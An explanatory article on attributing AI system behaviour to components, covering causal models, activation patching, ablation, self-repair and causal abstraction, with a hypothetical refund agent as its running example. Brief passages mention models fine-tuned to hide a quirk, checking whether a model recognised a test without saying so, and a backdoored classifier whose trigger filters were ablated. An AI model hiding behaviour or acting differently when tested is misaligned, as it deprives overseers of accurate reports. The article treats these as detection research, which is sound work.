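# Attributing the behaviour of deployed AI systems to their components or to the system as a whole

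## Components, system levels and what it means to attribute behaviour

Attributing a deployed AI system's behaviour means finding out which component caused it, or whether the way the components fit together caused it. A component is anything in the system that someone can change or replace, such as a layer of a neural network, a line of instructions, a software tool or one of several cooperating agents. An agent, in current usage, is a language model running in a software loop that lets it take actions and receive the results. The methods come from causal statistics, the study of neural networks' internals and ordinary debugging, and much of the conceptual groundwork comes from philosophy.

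In a hypothetical case, a retailer refunds purchases only within 30 days of delivery, and a customer requests a refund on day 47. A router agent, which sorts incoming messages, passes this one to a refunds agent with a note that the request looks eligible. The refunds agent queries the order database, receives the delivery date of a replacement item instead of the original, and pays out $180. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, includes a line about settling matters at first contact where possible.

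An engineer could blame the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, since a differently trained model might have caught the mismatch in dates. She could be more specific and blame a particular layer, or she could blame the system prompt, the database result or the router's note. She could also blame how the system was arranged, because the router's note was only a rough guess and the refunds agent had no instruction to recheck it, so no part of the system was responsible for checking the dates. Any of these explanations would be plausible in an incident report, and several can be true at once.

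### From attention heads to users

The innermost components of a deployed AI system are inside the model. A typical language model consists of dozens of layers in sequence. Each layer contains attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network that transforms the result. The model as a whole takes in text and produces probabilities for the next piece of text, so it cannot by itself carry out an action such as paying a refund.

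For that it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the action loop. Usage varies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the extra tools and memory. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) uses "harness" for all of it, including the retry logic and the handling of credentials. Zhu and Cai write a deployed system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to the system. A benchmark score then describes the whole of S. Their evidence is SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers rebuilt the commands and feedback through which a model edits software, and so changed what the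 same class of model could do. U does not include people whom the system affects but who delegate no authority to it. In the refund case, U is the retailer and not the customer, even though the customer's message started the process.

The serving infrastructure, the machines and software that run the model and route requests to it, sits between the model and the scaffold. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed the problem to three bugs. InfoQ (2025) places them in the infrastructure, the request routing and the compilation of the model's code. Anthropic's summary, quoted by Willison (2025), was that the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone".

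Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced very similar complaints the following spring to a different source, three changes in the software around the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* gives the dates. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a caching change that was meant to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. On 16 April it added a system-prompt line that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100, and wider tests later showed a 3 percent drop in quality. Each change reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, gradual decline.

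The evidence in this episode points to the scaffold, because Anthropic reported no degradation when developers reached the same models directly through its programming interface. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes an account affiliated with the company, which concluded that "the models themselves didn't regress". That is the company's own finding about its own product, though the reasoning behind it is sound. Still, the reasoning-effort change shows that attribution depends on where one draws the boundary between model and scaffold. The setting belongs to the scaffold, but it changes how much the model reasons before it answers, so a user who felt that the model had become less intelligent was not exactly wrong.

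The outermost layer is the multi-agent system, in which several agents act on each other's outputs. The agents can be linked by messages, structured calls or shared files. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) instead divides the influences on an agent into individual, social, structural and systemic levels, and uses these levels as a list of conditions to vary when testing where a behaviour comes from.

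### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who asks "What caused the refund?" may want to compare parts at the same level, such as the prompt line and the database result, or layer 12 and layer 20. They may also want to know whether the cause was any single part or the system's organisation, meaning how the components are connected, what each one receives, in which order and under which rules. Or they may want to know who is accountable for the $180.

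Causation and accountability can easily differ. The retailer may owe its shareholders an explanation whichever component failed, and the supplier of a database tool may be at fault under its contract even if the refund would have gone through anyway. Reid and colleagues define attribution as assigning causal responsibility to the agents and "principals" (the people or organisations they act for) whose actions produced an outcome, which treats causation and accountability as one practice. That makes sense for a governance framework, and they separately want an identifiable party to be answerable for each agent. But experiments and statistics can settle only the causal questions, because accountability also depends on duties, contracts and what someone could have foreseen.

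Reid and colleagues also hold that multi-agent failures "do not decompose across individual agents". This is a claim about organisation, and it does not yet describe most deployments. They consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that systems of deliberately connected agents were rare. Customer-service systems typically passed a query once, from a router to a specialist, with the whole original context attached, which left little room for miscommunication. The invented retailer uses a somewhat looser design.

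### Seeing and setting

The standard tool for making "caused" precise is the structural causal model: a set of variables, with an equation for each one that states how it depends on its immediate causes. Suppose the retailer's engineers search their records and notice that wrongful refunds cluster in the tickets where the agent looked something up in the policy handbook. They suspect that the handbook is misleading the agent. Let D = 1 if the customer disputes the delivery date, X = 1 if the agent consults the handbook, and Y = 1 if the refund breaks the policy. Suppose the true equations are

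D = u₁
X = f(D, u₂)
Y = g(D, u₃)

where the u terms stand for everything outside the model and vary independently of each other. X does not appear in the equation for Y, so the handbook has no effect on refunds. Disputes drive both. Say that 20% of tickets involve a dispute, that the agent consults the handbook in 90% of those and 10% of the rest, and that the refund breaks the policy in 90% of disputed tickets and 10% of the rest. (The numbers are those of an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), where a potassium deficiency makes someone both eat bananas and suffer migraines.) Among tickets where the agent consulted the handbook, the rate of wrongful refunds is

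P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.65

against about 0.12 where it did not. That looks damning for the handbook.

Now make the agent consult the handbook on every ticket. An intervention, written do(X = 1), sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they are. Formally, it deletes the equation for X, puts X = 1 in its place and keeps the equations for D and Y. Disputes are as common as before, so

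P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

and banning the handbook, do(X = 0), gives 0.26 as well. As *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains the difference, P(Y | X = x) describes the cases that happen to have X = x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) describes what would follow from setting X = x in all of them.

The gap between 0.65 and 0.26 comes from confounding, in which a common cause of the suspected cause and the outcome makes them correlate although neither produces the other. The gap can be much larger. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof for the limiting case, in which X and Y both simply copy a hidden variable that equals 1 with probability p. Then P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 1 however small p is, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is only p. The retailer could correct for confounding by comparing disputed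 tickets with other disputed tickets, among which the handbook makes no difference, but only if someone recorded which tickets were disputed.

The notation is also useful because do(X = x) makes us specify a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* notes that causes and effects in causal modelling are usually values of variables. On this view, "the weights caused it" is incomplete until we specify which other weights we are comparing them with. The choice matters because last month's version of the model might also have paid the refund, and a competitor's might not have.

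A component can affect an outcome along more than one path. Suppose the retailer adds a fallback agent that always pays the refund when the refunds agent refuses. The total effect of the refunds agent's decision, counting every path, is then zero, because the money is paid either way. Its direct effect, calculated with the fallback still doing nothing, as it actually did, is the whole refund. Someone who wants fewer wrongful refunds needs the total effect and should look at the fallback. The direct effect shows which agent's decision sent this particular payment.

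Components can also interact, so the effect of one depends on the state of another. Suppose 5% of refunds are wrongful under the old prompt with correct dates. The rate stays at 5% if only the "first contact" line is added or only the dates go wrong, but rises to 60% if both happen. The prompt line then has no effect when the dates are correct and adds 55 percentage points when they are wrong. An engineer who tests each change separately against the old set-up will find no effect from either. There is also no obvious way to divide the 55 points between the two changes, since neither raises the rate alone.

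### One refund or the refund rate

All these figures are rates over many tickets, whereas the customer's $180 was a single event. Philosophers distinguish causation between particular events from causation between types of event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* lists "singular", "token" and "actual" as names for the first, and "general", "type-level" and "population-level" for the second.

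Knowing a change's average effect may not be enough to explain a single case. Suppose the retailer assigns tickets at random to a new prompt or the old one, and finds wrongful refund rates of 11% with the new prompt and 6% with the old. Random assignment removes the confounding, so the new prompt raises the rate by 5 percentage points on average. But the retailer can't tell from these rates whether the old prompt would have prevented a particular wrongful refund that happened under the new one.

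A ticket can go wrong under both prompts, under neither, only under the new one or only under the old one. If 6% go wrong under both and 5% only under the new prompt, the chance that the new prompt made the difference in this case is 5/11, or about 0.45. If none go wrong under both, 11% go wrong only under the new prompt and 6% only under the old, the chance is 1. Both possibilities fit the experiment equally well, so the data can only place the chance between 0.45 and 1, and testing more tickets would not narrow that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the same figures for asbestos and lung cancer.

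*Causal quartets* (2023) points out that very different patterns of individual effects can produce the same average. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) applies this to attribution: if changing X would not have changed Y for a particular individual, X did not cause Y in that case, whatever the relationship between X and Y in the population.

Even complete knowledge of the equations does not settle every case. The natural test, whether the outcome would have been different without the suspected cause, fails when two causes were each sufficient. Research on failed agent runs uses a version of this test when it defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned failure into success. If the router's note and the wrong date would each have been enough for the refund, correcting only one would not have prevented it, so the test wrongly implies that neither was a cause. Halpern's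 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, fixes this by looking for a minimal set of variables that would change the outcome if changed together, with some others held at their actual values if necessary. Every member of such a set counts as a cause, so the note and the date are both causes. The definition also handles the case of the fallback agent, by holding fixed the fact that the fallback did not act. The encyclopedia's entry still concludes that no analysis so far matches intuition in every case.

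### Aggregates, arrangements and supervenience

A system property is a property of the whole, and it can relate to the parts in two ways. Some system properties are aggregates, such as the average error rate of the retailer's agents, weighted by how many tickets each one handles. This can be calculated from each agent's error rate and share of the tickets. Other system properties depend on how the parts are organised, such as whether a payment can leave the system before anything has checked the date. An agent that checks dates can stop a payment by refusing it if it runs before the agent that pays, but if the same two agents run in the opposite order, it can only report that the money has gone.

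Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), properties A supervene on properties B just in case no two things can differ in A without also differing in B. A molecule-for-molecule copy of a painting, for example, must share the original's colours and shapes, but not necessarily its price. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* describes the same relation in terms of determination, where B determines A when sameness in B implies sameness in A. An AI system's properties may supervene on B only if B includes the relations between components. Whether a payment can escape the date check supervenes on the agents together with the relations between them, but not on the agents taken one by one, as the two designs show. For attribution, then, a system property supervenes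 when it cannot differ unless some component property or some relation between components differs.

Supervenience alone does not identify which component matters, nor does it explain the system property or make it reducible to the components. But it is a problem for the do-operator, which assumes that someone can set one variable without changing the other mechanisms. No one can lower the average error rate without changing at least one agent's error rate or share of the tickets. The average and the individual rates will correlate in any set of records, but they are not distinct enough for one to cause the other in the ordinary sense. When component properties determine a system property in this way, several incompatible attributions can fit all the evidence equally well.

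## Intervening on layers and components inside a model

Anyone with a model's weights can intervene inside it far more cleanly than a retailer can intervene on its customers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a structural causal model. The prompt supplies the outside conditions, and researchers know the exact equation for every layer. They can set any internal value and let the rest of the network recompute. Hidden confounders, which made the handbook comparison unreliable, are not a problem here. The hard parts are choosing which value to set and interpreting the result when everything downstream changes in response.

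### Copying an activation between runs

An activation is the list of numbers that a component outputs at one position in the text. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the answer.

The researcher starts with a clean run. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model correctly continues with "Seattle", and the researcher saves its activations. The researcher then does a corrupted run, altering the input so that the model no longer gives that answer. This can mean changing words, such as "Space Needle" to "Eiffel Tower", or adding random noise to the vectors that represent the subject. Causal tracing, a form of patching used to look for stored facts, adds noise. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923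 to 0.001.

Finally, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, overwrites one activation with its saved clean value, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the output is "Seattle" again, the copied activation carried information that the answer depends on.

The usual measure is the logit difference (LD). A logit is the raw score that the model gives each candidate for the next piece of text before it converts the scores into probabilities, so the LD here is the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris". The normalised score is

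score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the LD is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the score is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, so the patch restores three quarters of the LD lost to the corruption. The score can't be read as a share of the credit, because another component might also score 0.75. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses a version of this score and notes that values can fall below 0 or above 1.

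The choice of measure can change how large an effect appears. If "Seattle" and "Paris" were the only candidates, the same three logit differences would correspond to probabilities for "Seattle" of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88, and the patch would appear to recover about 90% instead of 75%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends logit differences because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured how strongly the effects in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, concentrated on the last word-piece of the subject. The ratio was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using logit difference.

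Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Copying clean into corrupted tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted into clean tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose that either of two attention heads can supply "Seattle" on its own. Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, so both look important, but corrupting either one in the clean run changes nothing, so both look unimportant. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one does not bring the answer back, but corrupting either one removes it. Running both tests helps to tell these cases apart, though more than one set of components may pass them.

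### What to put in a component's place

Ablation replaces a component's output with a supposedly neutral value and measures the component's importance by how much the answer gets worse. A replacement is needed because later layers still take that output as input, and the choice of replacement determines which counterfactual the experiment tests.

An attention head in the refunds agent's model might carry the delivery date forward to the point of decision. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, which tests what the model would do if the head contributed nothing. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many tickets, which tests what the model would do if the output were typical but carried no information about this ticket. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output from another ticket, which tests what the model would do if the head carried that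 ticket's delivery date instead.

None of these methods cleanly removes a component. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, caution that ablation systematically shifts activations away from their normal values. The measured damage may then partly reflect how the network handles a state that never occurs in use.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, supply a way to measure the shift. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single attribute. For a given neuron, let m be the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. Overwriting the neuron with a value v then amounts to a dose

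λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its own value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about truth or falsity, and at λ = −1 it takes its partner's value.

Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. For the true statement, m = 4 and Δ = −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −4. This ablation pushes the neuron four times as far to the "false" side of the midpoint as the false statement does, rather than removing the signal. For the false statement, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = +4, which strengthens the existing signal.

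Mean ablation gives a dose near λ = 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 in individual cases. If the average is 4 and a particular pair has activations of 4.6 and 4.4, the dose is −5. In resample ablation, the dose depends on the prompt that supplies the replacement. In all three methods, the experimenter chooses the procedure but not the dose, which depends on the data. Ahmad and colleagues therefore set the dose themselves. They claim a regular relation between dose and response only for λ between −1 and 1, because the response levels off past full inversion.

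*How to use and interpret activation patching* advises patching over ablation in most situations. Patching from a closely matched prompt keeps each activation within its normal range, but the resulting mixture of clean and corrupted activations can still be one that no single prompt would produce.

### Direct and indirect effects

A component can influence the output directly or through later components, and the distinction between total and direct effects that applied to the fallback agent applies here too. Let X be the component, which the researcher changes from its clean value x to a replacement x′. Let M be the later components that react to X, with M(x) the values they take when X = x, and let Y be the output, such as a logit difference. Then

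total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))
natural direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))
natural indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Researchers measure the direct effect of X by changing X while holding all later components at their clean values. They measure the indirect effect by leaving X unchanged and giving the later components the values they would have taken if X had changed. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits at the end. A component's direct effect is therefore roughly its own contribution to the logits, apart from a final rescaling step.

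Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect when components interact. If Y = X + M + 2XM and M copies X, an ablation that changes X from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 4 to 0, a total effect of −4. Changing X while holding M at 1 gives an output of 1, so the direct effect is 1 − 4 = −3. Changing M while holding X at 1 also gives 1, so the indirect effect is −3 as well. The two sum to −6 rather than −4 because each includes the loss of the interaction term 2XM.

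Measuring the indirect effect with X already ablated, as Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) = −1, makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. But then the share of the effect that passes through M is 25%, whereas the original definition gives 75%. Researchers who claim that "most of the effect runs through layer 20" therefore need to state which definition they are using.

### Single paths, gradients and regression

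Path patching isolates one route through the network. To test the route from head A to a later head B, the researcher takes the clean residual stream that B reads, subtracts A's clean contribution and adds A's corrupted one. She then computes B's output from this altered input, inserts it into an otherwise clean run and measures the answer. Every other component that reads from A still receives A's clean contribution, so any change must have come through B. The Mamba study applies its normalised score to patched connections rather than whole components. The method takes a lot of compute because a thousand components can form about half a million ordered pairs.

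Gradients provide a cheaper approximation, which researchers call attribution patching. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the difference changes as the activation changes slightly. *Conversations* (2025) computes, for each activation a,

estimated effect = (a clean − a corrupted) × gradient in the corrupted run

A gradient-based estimate of patching effects scores every component at once with two forward passes and one backward pass, while exact patching needs a separate run for each component. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with each activation. If the output rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat, patching the activation from 0 to 3 adds 1 to the output, but the gradient-based estimate is 3. The estimate is therefore best used to pick candidates to check with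 exact patching.

All these methods usually change one thing at a time, and the refund example showed how that can go wrong, since neither the prompt line nor the wrong date had any effect alone. Shah and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by ablating many components together. Their method, COAR, removes a random subset of components, records the model's output, repeats this many times and fits a linear regression. If C is the set of ablated components, the fitted model is

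output after ablating C ≈ b + the sum of wᵢ over all components i not in C

where wᵢ is component i's estimated contribution to this particular prediction. A component's weight thus reflects its effect against many backgrounds of other missing components, which makes it a relative of the Shapley value.

They tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters, using 100,000 random ablations of 5% of the filters for each image. On ablations not used to fit the regression, its predictions correlated with the true outputs at 0.65, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating one filter at a time. They also used the weights to choose 25 filters to ablate in a smaller classifier with a planted backdoor, where a blue square in the image triggered the answer "airplane". Ablating those filters raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84% and changed accuracy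 on other images by no more than 1%.

COAR also gave predictive scores on two small language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2. But a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half the variance unexplained. A sum of separate weights also cannot represent an interaction, so it would only give the prompt line and the wrong date some credit each.

### Later layers that compensate

Ablating an important component often does less damage than expected. McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, each time using replacement activations from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of losing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because the loss should also disrupt the layers that depend on the ablated one.

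"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that when an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score (its logit), also lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, could not explain this because the model was trained without it.

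*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) writes the relation for a single head as

change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect) + self-repair

so ablating a head with a direct effect of 2.0 costs only 0.6 if self-repair restores 1.4. The same study fine-tuned a model on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Self-repair for one head grew steadily during this training and then shifted abruptly. A head's ablation score can thus change between versions of a model even if its own contribution does not.

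Compensation complicates attribution. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the circuit that takes over when that layer is removed. They suggest approaching the question with Halpern's definition of actual causation, which dealt with the fallback agent.

Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that much of this opposition exists before any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's addition. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pattern emerged during pretraining, and altering one layer's contribution changed the next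 layer's correction.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair is this kind of standing opposition. They varied the dose on the one or two neurons that carried most of the true-or-false signal in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and measured how much each later unit then contributed to the correct verdict. The contribution followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where a negative γ marks a counterweight, a unit that opposes the signal more as the signal gets stronger. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted two further doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. A backup that switched on only after a loss would instead stay flat and then jump.

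On this account, an ablation measures what a component adds after subtracting the effect of the components that usually counteract it. This is a reasonable quantity to measure, but it is not the component's direct contribution. The evidence covers a single task with a one-word answer, and the researchers selected units whose weights already linked them to words about truth and falsity. The two studies are also not easy to reconcile, since Patrawala and colleagues found no reversal between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, while Ahmad and colleagues found seven counterweight heads in GPT-2 Small.

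### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, which is used to locate where a model stores a fact, barely predicts how well editing a given layer will change that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, then used ROME, which rewrites one feed-forward weight matrix, to make the model give a false answer instead. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

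ROME's average success scores are above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which could leave little for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override what others have accumulated. Tracing may correctly show where information travels during a run and still be a poor guide to where changing the weights works best.

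Later work complicates this result but does not overturn it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt was phrased, so tracing locates the fact only approximately. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked positions. Tracing agreed closely with gradient scores and with ablation in both models, but its correlation with editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and only 0.33 in Dream. The LLaDA figure shows that tracing results and editing success can correlate across layers. Hase and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact.

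### Reading activations in larger models

Many interpretability tools read activations without changing them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested whether such tools help an agent predict what drives a model's behaviour.

The CHIVE pipeline looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to mostly real user prompts and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to a and b cut this to 1 in 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

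The researchers used such experiments to build 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour, some true and some false. A predictor agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Without tools, it scored 0.814 on AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true claim above a random false one. It scored 0.810 with a tool that answers questions about activations, 0.808 with one that describes activations in plain language, and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into labelled features. The tools did not improve GPT-5.5's score either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the plain-language tool.

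The tools changed the agent's answers for the worse about as often as for the better. Their output usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never the causal link between them. The plain-language descriptions contained such a link for 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, and the agent wrongly concluded that the default did not matter.

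These tools had done well in earlier tests on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide a quirk. In those models, the quirk often appears in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The result is not evidence against patching, because the researchers allowed only read-only tools. An agent that could intervene would come close to running the experiment whose outcome it had to predict.

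Anthropic uses activation-reading tools in its system cards, the safety reports on its models, to investigate questions such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues defend this use on the company's Alignment Science Blog, but advise treating causal claims from the tools as only suggestive until an intervention confirms them. A developer can run such interventions on its own model, and a first search using gradients takes little compute. But the 2026 evidence on compensation comes mainly from models of under 10 billion parameters, and its numbers may not carry over to frontier models.

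People without access to the weights can still edit prompts, which costs roughly $2 per investigation in CHIVE. These edits show which part of the input mattered, but not which layer or head used it. Asking the model itself adds less than one might hope. Karvonen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and it was about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. In a separate test on two 8-billion-parameter models, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own when trained on the same data, so there was no sign that either used information about its own workings that the other lacked.

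## When several internal explanations fit the same model

Patching and ablation show that a component matters to an answer. An engineer investigating the refunds agent would usually want to know more, such as whether some layer determines if the 30 days have passed and whether later layers act on the result. Answering this means making a claim about which algorithm the model runs and where. Researchers test such claims with causal abstraction, a strict standard that several conflicting algorithms can still meet in the same network.

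### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction compares two causal models. The detailed one is the network with all its activations, and the high-level one is a short algorithm with a few named variables. A map τ translates the network's state into values of those variables, and a second map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

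τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes activation patching, causal tracing, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in these terms. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone does not determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located. A constructive abstraction specifies these locations by assigning each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

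A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1:

h₁ = a + b
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

The network's answer is 1 if its output exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A candidate algorithm computes P = "a or b" and Q = "a and b", then returns "P and not Q". The map τ sets P = 1 when h₁ is at least 1, and Q = 1 when h₂ is 1.

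A researcher can test the match with interchange interventions. She runs the network on a base input, but replaces the value of the neuron assigned to a variable with its value from a run on a source input. She then checks whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap. For example, if the base is (0, 0), the source is (1, 1) and she swaps P, the network has h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so it answers 1. The algorithm has P = 1 and Q = 0, so it also answers 1.

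Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the two answers agree. Four inputs make 16 pairs, and the answers agree on all 16 for both P and Q, so each has an IIA of 1.

Another algorithm counts the ones to get a total, S, and outputs 1 if S = 1. If h₁ alone represents S, five of the 16 pairs disagree and the IIA falls to 0.69. If h₁ and h₂ together represent S, all 16 agree, so the network also implements the counting algorithm. The two explanations are compatible because S = P + Q, which makes the count a coarser description of the same computation. Two explanations conflict only if they describe the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but posit different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places.

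### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations of the same model. They trained simple layered networks, called perceptrons, to compute Boolean functions and kept them small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

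In one search, they looked for circuits, meaning subnetworks that still give every correct answer on their own, and then for a logic gate that fitted each neuron's activations. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could stand for its variables with an IIA of 1. Neither search produced a unique answer to any of the four questions one might ask.

| What one might want to know | Perfect answers in the XOR network |
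|---|---|
| Which circuit does the work | 85 circuits |
| What a given circuit computes step by step | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm the network runs | both of the two algorithms tested |
| Where a given algorithm sits | 159 minimal placements across the two algorithms |

The circuits and their interpretations alone make 45,543 explanations, but this count overstates the variety because some interpretations barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second XOR network. In the first few, one first-layer neuron computes "not both inputs" and another computes "neither input". A later neuron receives both outputs. It is labelled "at least one of these is true" in one interpretation and a copy of "not both" in another. These labels would give different results only if "neither" were true while "not both" was false, which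 no input can produce.

Other differences in the list are more serious. One neuron has three levels of activity, and what it is said to represent depends on which of two cutoffs is used to convert those levels to 0 and 1. With the lower cutoff, the neuron represents whether the inputs are equal, and with the higher cutoff, whether both inputs are 1.

The algorithm-first search on this second network tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and four fitted. Two of the four use the same neurons and differ only in which state is labelled 1. But in each of those two, the test for "either input" (or its negation) can be placed on either of two neurons, so its location is ambiguous even if we ignore the difference in labelling.

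Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search, excluding networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

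Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Adding noise during training cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model in this way. The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its small final layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that real models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why.

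### Maps that run the algorithm themselves

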